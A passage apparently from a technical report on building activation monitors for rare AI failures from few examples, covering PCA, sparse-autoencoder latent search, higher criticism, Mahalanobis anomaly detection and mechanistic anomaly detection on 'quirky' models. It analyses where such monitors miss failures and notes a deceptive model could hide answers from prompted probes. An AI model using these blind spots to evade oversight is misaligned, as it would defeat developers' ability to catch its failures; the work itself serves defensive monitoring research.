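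Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found real activations in which the two kinds of probe point in very different directions. He recorded Qwen3-1.7B's activations just before it responded to factual questions, and compared those for 147 questions it refused to answer with those for 402 it answered wrongly. The line between the two class averages lay almost entirely in the plane of the top two principal components. A logistic regression probe trained on 16 components pointed 63 degrees away from that line, mostly outside the plane. The activations for wrong answers varied strongly along the line between the averages, so the trained probe could separate individual refusals from wrong answers better by pointing in a different direction.

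Some information lies beyond the first few components. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for a model's internal record of position in a tree while it worked out paths between the tree's nodes. They kept ten components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. Their probes improved when they kept more, so the first ten had missed some of the signal. They also tried removing the directions the probes had found from the model's activations. This damaged the model's answers less when they had kept more components, and they conclude that the additional directions mattered less to the model's computation. A monitor can still use those directions, because a direction can reveal a failure without causing it.

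All the concepts in these tests were common in the data. This makes PCA more likely to keep them, because the positive examples add variance along the direction that separates the classes. Quaremba and colleagues, for example, ran PCA on data in which half the texts were machine-written. Rare failures add almost no variance along the separating direction, and they add none if PCA is fit only on normal examples.

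Njaradi and colleagues ran PCA both on ordinary training text and on each task's own examples, which allows a partial check of whether PCA on ordinary text gives the relevant directions a lower rank. For the larger model, the best number of directions averaged about 424 of 1,024 across the nine tasks with ordinary text and 321 with the task's own examples, which fits that idea. The evidence is mixed, though, because they describe the opposite tendency in their main test on film reviews.

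### Directions from other kinds of failure

A developer who has many examples of other failures can use their labels to choose directions. With five well-studied types of failure, the differences between each type's average activation and the normal average span a subspace of at most five dimensions. With ten examples of a new type in the reference setting, a probe confined to this subspace beats the full-space probe if the subspace contains more than about 6% of the new type's squared signal. If it contains 30%, the separation is 2.09, and the confined probe catches about 40% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate.

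The developer can also score the part of the activations outside the subspace and combine the two scores. With equal noise, their errors are independent, so the squared separation of their best weighted mix is the sum of their squared separations. In the example, adding the outside score raises s only from 2.09 to 2.16. But if the new failure had nothing in common with the old ones, the outside score would still provide nearly all of the original 0.78. The weights are hard to choose because ten failures give only a rough estimate of the best ones.

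Finding the shared subspace also requires failure examples. In the reference setting, the difference of means for a type with 100 known failures has 28% of its squared length along the true direction, compared with 80% for 1,000 failures. If the developer uses a direction estimated from 100 failures of one type, the retained share for a new type is therefore 28% of what the true direction would give. Pooling several types reduces this error if they all share one direction, but not if each contributes a different one.

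Experiments have given mixed results on how much related tasks share directions. Quaremba and colleagues compared the activation directions for machine-written text across 16 datasets with different subjects, languages, text generators and writing tasks. The directions were very similar within each of four groups of datasets and moderately similar between groups. When scores were averaged across all layers, probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others in its group had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.99.

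Yao and colleagues found much less agreement for rhetorical questions. The cosine between the directions learned from Twitter and from Reddit was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. Probes still transferred with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8, but they ranked different questions at the top. On the Reddit data, the Reddit direction ranked questions that structured a long argument highest, while the Twitter direction ranked short, sharp ones highest. One of the Twitter direction's top three questions was a real request for information.

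With equal noise, a cosine of 0.2 to 0.4 means one direction contains 4% to 16% of the other's squared signal. In the reference setting with ten failures, 4% is roughly the break-even share for keeping a single direction, and 16% would give a separation of 1.57. Borrowing a direction could therefore range from worthless to very useful, even when both datasets carry the same label. Sampling error in the two learned directions probably makes them look less similar than they are. None of these experiments tested transfer from one type of rare failure to another, such as from lying to sabotage, where the overlap could be even smaller.

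### Directions from the failures themselves

*Discriminant analysis* also uses labels to find a subspace. It finds the directions along which the class averages differ most, relative to the variation within each class. With C classes there are at most C − 1 such directions. Several known failure types and a normal class can therefore give a useful subspace, but ten failures of one type and a normal class give only one direction. That direction is already the probe, so finding it first saves no failure examples.

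A developer who chooses directions by looking at the failures uses those failures twice, first to choose the directions and then to train the probe. If the shift is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, the 32 coordinates with the largest average shift in ten failures are mostly those with the largest estimation errors. A difference-of-means probe on these 32 has a separation of about 0.19, compared with 0.07 for a random projection and 0.78 for the full space. It does better than the random projection because most of the chosen coordinates have the right sign. The compression formula assumes that the directions are chosen independently of the failures used to train the probe, so it would be badly wrong if the developer applied it to the apparent signal in these coordinates.

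A developer might also look for the directions in which failures differ among themselves, for example because there are several variants. The *Davis–Kahan theorem* limits how far such a direction can be from the true one. A common form of it is

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / g,

where θ is the angle between the true and estimated leading directions, g is the gap between the two largest true variances, and ‖E‖ is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. With ten failures in 4,096 dimensions, noise with a true variance of 1 produces an apparent variance of about 450 in some direction. Since a sine can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound says nothing unless the failures vary along their leading direction with a standard deviation at least 30 times that of the noise.

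The theorem covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. If the failures have an extra variance of 16 along one direction, the theorem requires several thousand failures to guarantee that the estimated direction is within 30 degrees of the true one. In the spiked model, the estimate becomes better than a random direction above a threshold of only 16 failures, so ten are too few. But it is still poor at 100 failures, where the typical angle is about 61 degrees.

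The theorem can overstate how many normal examples PCA needs, for a different reason. In the example with variances of 1/i, the 32nd and 33rd directions differ in variance by less than 0.001, so even a million normal examples aren't enough for the theorem to guarantee that the top 32 estimated directions span the right subspace. In practice, the main risk is that PCA mixes up directions near the cut-off, which matters only if the failure lies along one of them.

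## Do sparse features reduce the number of failures needed?

Compression reduces the number of failures needed only if the developer picks good directions before looking at the failures. Using sparse features relies instead on the assumption that the failure shows up in a few latents of a large dictionary. Nobody knows which latents those are, so the developer has to search the whole dictionary. The number of failures this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of latents, so searching a million latents doesn't take many more failures than searching 16,000.

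### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up one learned direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value. With more latents than coordinates, there are endless ways to do this exactly, most of them meaningless, so developers also require sparsity. Some versions add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. "TopK" versions keep only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 512,000 latents, of which 64 could be non-zero at a time.

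Sparsity doesn't guarantee that each latent represents a recognisable concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a low training loss alone does not make the latents interpretable.

### Searching for one latent

Suppose one latent marks the failure, and its average is δ standard deviations higher in failures than in normal runs. A developer averages every latent over the n failures and checks how far each average lies from the normal one. With ample normal data, the standard error of each difference is 1/√n, so the marker lies about δ√n standard errors above normal. Among D irrelevant latents, the largest chance deviation is about √(2 ln D) standard errors. The marker rises above it when

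n > 2 ln D / δ².

At δ = 1, this is about 19 failures for D = 16,384 and 28 for D = 1,000,000. Making the dictionary 61 times larger adds about eight failures, whereas a difference-of-means probe on 61 times as many coordinates needs 61 times as many failures. With 19 failures for the smaller dictionary or 28 for the larger, the marker ranks first about two times in three. For a 95% chance of ranking first, the developer needs about 33 failures for the smaller dictionary and 43 for the larger.

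A developer who has found the marker may still have a poor monitor. A single latent with δ = 1 gives a separation of 1, so the monitor catches 9% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the latent carried the whole signal of the reference setting (δ = 4), two or three failures would usually be enough to identify it, and the monitor would catch 95% at the same false-alarm rate. A difference-of-means probe on the raw activations needs about 85 failures to reach a separation of 2.

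### Latents that are usually off

Most latents are zero most of the time, so a bell curve describes them badly. It is often simpler to record only whether a latent *fires*, meaning its value is above zero at some point in the run.

Suppose one latent fires in every failure, and each of the others fires by chance in 1% of runs. An irrelevant latent fires in all n failures with probability 0.01ⁿ. Among a million latents, the expected number of false matches is one after three failures, 0.01 after four and 0.0001 after five. This is the most favourable case for sparse features, and it depends on the latents being independent, equally rare and perfectly reliable.

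A developer needs more failures if latents fire more often. At a firing rate of 10%, it takes six failures to leave one false match among a million latents, and at 50% it takes 20. Long conversations raise the rate because they give each latent more chances to fire. If the latents in Tillman and Mossing's dictionary all fired equally often, each would fire on 1 token in 8,000, and in about 12% of conversations of 1,000 tokens. A developer would then need about six failures, rather than three, to leave one false match.

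Real firing rates vary widely. If 1,000 latents each fire in half of all runs, about 31 of them will fire in all five of a developer's failures by chance. The developer can easily discard these, because normal examples show that they fire too often to be useful alarms. Very rare latents can mislead a developer who ranks latents by standard errors. Suppose a million latents each fire in 1 run in 10,000. About 500 of them will fire at least once in five failures, and a single firing puts a latent about 45 standard errors above its normal average. Under the √(2 ln D) rule, the largest deviation expected by chance would be only 5.3 standard errors. The developer can avoid this mistake by counting firings instead, because on average only 0.1 of the million latents would fire in two or more of the five failures.

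The marker may also miss some failures. If it fires in 60% of them, it has an 8% chance of firing in all five. Accepting any latent that fires in at least three of the five would catch the marker 68% of the time, but would also produce about ten false matches among a million latents that each fire 1% of the time. With ten failures and a minimum of five firings, the marker is caught 83% of the time and the expected number of false matches is 0.02.

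Correlated latents are the most serious problem. If all five failures come from coding conversations, and 500 latents fire in nearly every coding conversation, all 500 will match the failures. Collecting more failures from coding conversations won't rule them out, but comparing the failures with normal coding conversations will, because the same latents fire there too. Correlation can also be harmless, as when latents come in groups of ten near-copies. The search then has a tenth as many independent candidates, which reduces the number of failures needed by about five at δ = 1, and picking a near-copy of the right latent makes little difference.

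### A signal spread over several latents

The more latents share the signal, the weaker it is in each one. If q latents share a total signal size of Δ equally, each shifts by Δ/√q, and picking out any one takes 2q ln D/Δ² failures. The table applies this to a dictionary of 16,384 latents, assuming that the latents vary independently and preserve the reference setting's signal size of 4. The last column assumes that the developer keeps every latent above the best possible threshold and weights those latents by their average shift.

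| Latents sharing the signal | Shift of each latent | Failures needed to pick out one | Separation with ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 36 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 121 | 0.4 |

A difference-of-means probe on the 4,096 raw coordinates has a separation of 0.78 with the same ten failures. Sparse features therefore work much better than raw coordinates if ten latents share the signal, equally well if about 30 do, and worse if 100 do. They can do worse because the dictionary has four times as many coordinates that add noise.

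The number of latents needed to detect a concept depends partly on the type of autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts in photographs and Yelp reviews. Among ReLU autoencoders, several latents together scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts. Across both ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K latent scored best for 12 of the 15. Requiring several latents to fire together removes false matches but also misses some true examples, since each latent may cover a different part of the concept.

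### Useful features that are both few and weak

In the table's third row, ten failures are too few to identify any particular useful latent, but a probe on the selected latents still does better than chance. Donoho and Jin (2008) studied this situation in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*. It also arises when geneticists measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. They used a method called *higher criticism*, which uses the data to set the threshold for selecting features.

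The developer first gives each latent a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a shift at least as large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If no latent were useful, the i-th smallest would be about i/D. Higher criticism calculates

√D (i/D − π₍ᵢ₎) / √((i/D)(1 − i/D)),

where π₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value. It finds the i that makes this largest and keeps the latents up to that point. For example, if 30 of 16,384 latents have p-values of 0.001 or less, chance accounts for about 16 of them, and the score at the 30th is about 2.5. The method detects an excess of small p-values without having to say which of them are real.

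The best threshold often keeps more useless features than useful ones. In the table's third row, it keeps about 28 latents, about 22 of them useless. Donoho and Jin found that when signals are very weak, higher criticism keeps many more useless features than standard methods but misses fewer useful ones, and comes close to the ideal threshold. Limiting the share of useless features among those kept, as scientists usually do, makes classification fail in cases where higher criticism succeeds. A developer who wants a list of latents that explain the failure should therefore use a stricter threshold than one who wants the best monitor.

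Donoho and Jin also mapped where selection can succeed. Their theory describes the share of useful features as D^(−β), so a larger β means fewer useful features. It measures their strength by r. For a monitor with ample normal examples, r = nδ²/(2 ln D), which is the failure count as a fraction of the number needed to pick out one latent. As D grows, the boundary between failure and success approaches

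- r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1.

If 100 of a million latents are useful, β is 2/3 and the boundary is at r = 1/6. At δ = 1, reaching that boundary takes about five failures, compared with 28 to pick out a single latent. If ten are useful, reaching the boundary takes about ten failures.

Below the boundary, a better algorithm won't help, as Jin proved in *Impossibility of successful classification when useful features are rare and weak* (2009). Moryoussef and Kipnis extended the result to many classes in *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026). They show that, in the limit, no classifier beats chance below the boundary, while selecting features by higher criticism and then simply comparing each example with the class averages becomes almost perfectly accurate above it. Sorting examples into many classes is strictly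 harder if the number of classes grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Moryoussef and Kipnis assume equal numbers of examples in each class and leave unequal numbers to future work.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. In the last row of the table, the theoretical boundary is about three failures, yet ten failures give a separation of only 0.4. In the theory, the combined signal of the useful features grows without bound as the dictionary grows, and a signal size of 4 is too small for the theory's prediction to be accurate. The formula shows how sparsity trades off against strength, but it isn't reliable enough for a developer to use in deciding how many failures to collect.

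A method designed for rare events has a similar gap between theory and practice. In *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the *adaptive lasso*, a logistic regression that penalises a feature more heavily if a preliminary fit gave it a small weight. They proved that, as the data grow, it selects exactly the right features with probability approaching 1. As in logistic regression without selection, the precision of the weights depends on the number of rare events. The conditions for the proof depend on the number of candidate features only through its logarithm. They also require the smallest weight of any useful feature to be large compared with √(ln q/n), where q is the number of useful features.

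These conditions include a preliminary fit good enough to separate useful features from useless ones, which may not be possible with ten failures and 16,384 latents. Developers often discard most normal examples to save computation. According to the paper, earlier rules for choosing which examples to keep depended on the units of each feature, so rescaling a useless feature could make the chosen sample worse. Latents have very different typical sizes, so developers who use them to choose examples should use a rule that doesn't depend on scale.

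### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

The largest test of sparse probes found no general advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence mentions a living room. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the sparse probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

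Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a developer who has five kinds of probe on raw activations and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then added sparse probes to the options and measured whether the test score improved. This method avoids picking the best of many sparse probes by their test scores, which would make sparse probes look better than they are.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran this comparison with 2 to 1,024 training examples, and with positive shares from 5% to 95%. The sparse probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting, even though the developer chose one for up to 40 of the datasets. With plenty of balanced data, the developer chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. In a third test, the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression on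 raw activations. The sparse probe again had no advantage.

These results are consistent with the logarithmic formula, which assumes that a few latents carry the signal. They suggest that this is uncommon for ordinary concepts, or that raw-activation probes already work too well to leave much room for improvement. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of about 97, a ridge probe trained on ten failures had a separation of 2.9 for a failure along the 20th noisiest direction. Sparse features would give only 2.6 if ten latents shared the signal. A sparse probe gains most when noise is nearly equal in every direction, but in real activations the noise differs considerably between directions.

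The method of choosing latents may also have hurt the sparse probes when examples were very scarce. It ranked latents by the raw difference between class averages, which favours latents with large values. For example, if an irrelevant latent has a standard deviation of 10, its average over five failures will typically be off by about 4.5, enough to outrank a perfect marker that rises from 0 to 1. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the same rule and acknowledge the problem. They cite a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that rescaling the latents helps when a probe keeps fewer than 32 of them, but is unnecessary when it keeps more.

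Tyagi and Heimersheim, whose experiments come closer to a monitor for rare failures, kept 1,024 latents because Kantamneni and colleagues had seen gains continue up to about 500, though with many more positive examples. With the ten failures in the reference setting, a difference-of-means probe on the top 1,024 latents would have a separation of only about 0.7, even if one latent carried the whole signal. A probe on that latent alone would have a separation of 4. The L1 penalty can recover some of this loss by setting weights to zero.

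For Gemma-2-9b, Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried a dictionary of 262,000 latents, and it did worse than the one with 16,384. The search formula predicts that finding an equally good latent in the larger dictionary takes only about 29% more failures. But the larger dictionary also had fewer latents active at a time, 259 compared with 408. Sparser codes are easier to read but discard more of the activation, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that probes did better with more active latents.

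### Where sparse probes do better

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their main sparse probe took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (*max-pooling*) and used the 1,000 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. It generally beat a probe on the raw activation at the last token. Ten latents were enough for competitive performance on harassment when the probe was trained on the largest training set.

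Max-pooling suits latents because a marker may fire on a single token. If it fires on one token in a 1,000-token text, averaging divides its value by 1,000, and a probe that reads only the last token will usually miss it. Individual raw coordinates are rarely meaningful, and Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling them didn't help. For sentiment, where the last token already holds most of the information, max-pooled latents did worse than last-token probes when data was scarce.

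The choice of baseline probe explains part of the difference between the two studies. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, sparse probes beat raw-activation probes on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the sparse features across the text raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text through learned attention, so some of the apparent benefit of sparsity came from reading more tokens.

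Tillman and Mossing's most data-efficient method was to add a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and train a probe on the model's activation just before it answered. This helped most when there were few training examples, and combining it with sparse features added little. The method needs extra computation for each text, and the developer has to be able to describe the failure in words. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question could prompt a deceptive model to hide the answer. A sparse probe doesn't prompt the model in this way, because it uses activations the model has already produced.

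Sparse probes don't reliably generalise better to unfamiliar text. In two of Tillman and Mossing's four tests on a new language or conversation format, sparse probes transferred worse than last-token probes that scored similarly on familiar text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression on raw activations generalised better than sparse probes did across eight datasets that differed from the training data.

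A single latent can have an advantage when the training labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences, and noticed that many of the sentences it fired on in a standard grammar dataset were labelled "grammatical". They took a vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote far more often than logistic regression on raw activations, and more often than a probe on 128 latents. This is probably because a classifier with only one input has little freedom to learn the errors. A single latent could therefore help a developer who has unknowingly labelled some failures as normal. However, the same researchers later found that logistic regression on raw activations could also reveal the mislabelled sentences.

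### Reading the latents

Defenders of sparse autoencoders often respond to the probing results by arguing that the latents are easier to interpret. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using them to find concepts that researchers don't yet know to look for. A developer with five unexplained failures might learn more from a list of latents that fire in all five than from a classifier with thousands of weights.

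Interpretable latents can also reduce the number of failures needed. If a developer can use descriptions to rule out all but 1,000 of a million latents, the search at δ = 1 takes about 14 failures instead of 28. In the on/off case, three failures leave about one false match, and a person can read the text that activates each candidate. This reduction depends on the descriptions being right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about names of researchers and scientific authors. A developer looking for a latent that detects Italian places would have ruled it out if they trusted the description.

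Sparse dictionaries are also becoming less necessary for obtaining readable features. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates any given direction in Qwen3.6-27B. They tested it on 334 directions, each the difference between the average activations of 48 texts with a concept and 48 without it. From eight samples of the generated text, another model picked the right concept out of ten options 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% from the best-matching passages in 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

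A developer could use this method to interpret a difference-of-means probe without a dictionary. But a probe trained on ten failures has a much less accurate direction than one trained on 48 positives. In the reference setting, only about 4% of the squared length of the ten-failure probe's weights lies along the true direction, so the generated text would partly describe noise. A search for a single latent avoids this problem because each latent's direction was fixed before the failures occurred.

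### Failures missing from the dictionary

The search formula assumes that the dictionary has a latent for the failure. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of latents and learns them by reconstructing a model's activations on ordinary text. A latent for something very rare barely reduces the average reconstruction error, so training favors latents for common things.

Tillman and Mossing trained their dictionary on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Suppose each chat has 1,000 tokens, and 1 in 100,000 chats contains a failure that shows in ten of its tokens. The chat data would then contain about 77 failures and 770 relevant tokens, while the average latent would fire nearly a million times in the same data. Their training process also treats a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, and pushes some dead latents to represent whatever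 the others leave out. A latent that fired only in these failures would typically go 100 million tokens without firing, so it would repeatedly count as dead and could be pushed to represent something else.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a gap of this kind in a dictionary trained on photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts. The researchers retrieved four images using the latent that best matched this feature, and none of them showed it. They concluded that the autoencoder had seen too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

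A latent can also cover only part of a concept. In Kantamneni and colleagues' living-room dataset, one latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. A developer whose failures were all in English would have no warning that the latent works poorly in French.

Training on more ordinary text may not fill the gaps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how well the single best latent classifies text. In one configuration, a dictionary trained on a selected hundredth of the data scored 0.73, while one trained on the full amount scored 0.67. The paper also shows that dictionaries can behave similarly overall without containing the same features, so a latent that marks a failure in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another.

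*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training a specialised autoencoder on text from one domain, so that the domain's rare concepts make up a larger share of the data. This could help if a developer knows which domain the failures occur in. In the example above, if one domain contained 1% of chats and all of the failures, training only on that domain would make failures 100 times as common in the data, or 1 in 1,000 chats. The method would not help with failures scattered across every kind of conversation.

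Some rare failures may be new combinations of common concepts, such as writing code while concealing something from the user. The dictionary may then have a latent for each part, and the developer can search for pairs that fire together. A million latents form about 500 billion pairs, but the number of failures needed at δ = 1 only rises from 28 to about 54, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each latent fires independently in 1% of normal runs, three failures leave an average of about 0.5 false matches among all the pairs. Latents for related subjects often fire together, though, so the real number of false matches would be higher.

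Even a close match doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the right latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* also measured how well the latents of untrained autoencoders matched labelled concepts. The scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, even though these autoencoders had learned nothing. A developer can check whether a candidate latent fires on a failure that wasn't used to choose it, but this requires setting aside at least one of the few failures available.

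## What can be detected without any failure examples?

A developer with no confirmed failures can still build a monitor. They can flag activations that look unusual compared with normal examples, or use a direction that separates two kinds of output that are easy to produce on demand, such as a model's honest and dishonest answers to simple questions. Both methods assume something about how failures appear in the activations, which is hard to check without any examples of failures.

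### Distance from the normal centre

The standard measure of how unusual an activation x is, the *Mahalanobis distance*, is

√((x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀)),

where μ₀ is the centre of the normal activations and Σ₀ is their covariance matrix, which a developer can estimate from normal examples alone. Like linear discriminant analysis, the formula rescales each direction by its noise. If normal activations are Gaussian, sorting examples by this distance also sorts them from most to least probable. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) derives this relationship for a detector of linguistic anomalies.

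For a normal example, the squared distance is the sum of d squared random numbers, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). A failure adds Δ² to the average, which is a shift of

Δ²/√(2d)

standard deviations. In the reference setting (d = 4,096 and Δ = 4), this is 16/90.5, or about 0.18. If the developer knew 32 dimensions that held the whole signal and ignored the rest, the shift would be 2. The table shows how the score loses power as it takes in more dimensions.

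| Dimensions used | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 0.995 | 92% |
| 32 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 4,096 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 2% |

A linear probe with the right direction would catch 95% of failures in every row because it ignores noise in all other directions, while the Mahalanobis distance adds that noise up. In the full space, even a probe trained on one confirmed failure does slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.57.

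Anomaly detection has an advantage when failures differ from one another. If every failure shifts the activations by the same amount but in a different direction, the mean of the failures is close to the mean of the normal activations, and a difference-of-means probe learns almost nothing. The Mahalanobis distance works as well as it would if the failures shared a direction, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the shift.

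Failures are probably harder to detect in real activations than the table suggests. If the overall noise level varies by 5% between normal runs, perhaps because some texts are longer or stranger, the squared distance varies by about 10%, or 410. A failure adds only 16 to the squared distance, which is 0.04 standard deviations.

### Testing a group of suspects

Anomaly detection works much better on groups. Suppose users have complained about m runs, and the developer wants to know whether those runs differ from normal ones at all. Averaging their activations divides the noise variance by m. If all m runs are failures, the squared distance of the average from the normal centre is higher than chance would produce by

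mΔ²/√(2d)

standard deviations. In the reference setting, this reaches 3 at about 17 runs. A test with a 1% chance of a false positive would then detect the difference about 73% of the time.

The test gets its power from comparing pairs. The inner product of two failures averages 16 but has a chance variation of about 64, so one pair provides almost no evidence. Seventeen failures form 136 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the chance variation to about 5.5, leaving the average inner product 2.9 times as large. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of runs, so the number of runs needed grows with √d, rather than with d as it does for learning a probe.

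| Dimension d | Failures needed to show a difference (3 standard deviations) | Failures needed to train a probe with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 21 |
| 4,096 | 17 | 85 |
| 16,384 | 34 | 341 |
| 65,536 | 68 | 1,365 |

Testing whether failures differ from normal runs takes fewer examples than training a probe to detect them, because the test estimates one number, the squared distance between the centres, while a probe needs a weight for every dimension. Noise adds about d/m to the squared length of the estimated shift. In the test, the developer can subtract this expected amount, leaving only random variation of about √(2d)/m. The developer can't subtract the noise from a probe's weights, because its direction is unknown. With 17 failures in the reference setting, a developer could be fairly sure that the failures differ from normal runs, but a probe trained on them would catch only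 9% of new failures at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The figure of 17 runs applies only if every suspect is a failure. If half are, the centre of the group moves half as far, so the test needs four times as many runs, or about 68. If one in ten is a failure, it needs about 1,700.

A positive result also doesn't show what the difference is. As in the search for latents, the developer has to compare coding sessions that users complained about with normal coding sessions, ideally of similar length and language. Even then, users may complain more often about hard problems, in which case the test would detect the difficulty.

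### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a model's internal activity to detect when it produces an answer for an unusual reason, even if the answer looks fine. This approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, requires a set of trusted examples but no assumption about what a failure looks like.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a test for the idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The researchers trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice, and to use a fixed but unreliable rule, such as a faulty shortcut for judging sums, when the prompt named Bob. They fitted a detector using only Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The detector fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of probes at every layer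 and scored new examples by their Mahalanobis distance from it.

This method reached an average AUROC of 0.95, according to a later post by EleutherAI. But a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the prompt contained the word "Alice", and a real failure is unlikely to come with such a clear label. The researchers therefore introduced many Alice-like and Bob-like names, and kept the test names out of the trusted examples. This made detection harder on most tasks.

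Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran the harder version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, science questions and text sentiment. They trained some detectors on trusted examples alone. They call this the online setting because it corresponds to catching a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, detectors could also use the unlabeled test examples.

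Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they tried the *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the region around an example is with the regions around its nearest neighbours. They applied both to raw activations and to *attributions*, which estimate how strongly each part of the network affects the answer. Another detector counted the sparse-autoencoder latents that fired on a test example but never on a trusted one. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the test examples by the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to the direction in which they still vary most. It adapts SPECTRE, the refinement of spectral signatures described earlier.

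| Detector | Data available | Mean AUROC, Mistral 7B | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | Trusted only | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | Trusted only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor, attributions | Trusted only | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Count of new latents | Trusted only | not reported | 0.74 |
| Quantum entropy, activations | Trusted and unlabelled test | 0.94 | 0.79 |

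Small differences in the table mean little. The earlier EleutherAI post gives 0.87, not 0.82, for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations.

Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.89 or more on each of the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on each of the other five. In three of those five, the model hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. In the other two, populations and sentiment, it had learned to do so, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average.

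The Mahalanobis formula explains much of this pattern. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the Alice and Bob centres by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If noise were equal across the 4,096 dimensions of these models, the two ratios would correspond to signal sizes of about 6 and 20, and the formula would predict AUROCs of about 0.62 and over 0.99. The ratio in the reference setting is only 0.004.

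Changing the detector made less difference than changing the task. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the latent count. Scores from attribution-based detectors were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attributions with activations didn't improve the results.

The offline detector may lose its advantage when failures are rare. Johnston and colleagues point out that SPECTRE was designed for rare anomalies, while the anomalies in their test data were not rare. If only 1 in 1,000 test examples were a failure, the extra variance that quantum entropy relies on would usually be indistinguishable from noise, as it is for spectral signatures.

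### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An anomaly detector can fail when its inputs change in a harmless way, as happened with the science questions in EleutherAI's test. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's hard questions therefore looked very different from the trusted examples, even though the model answered them as it should. The average AUROC on this task was 0.52 for Mistral, close to the chance level of 0.5.

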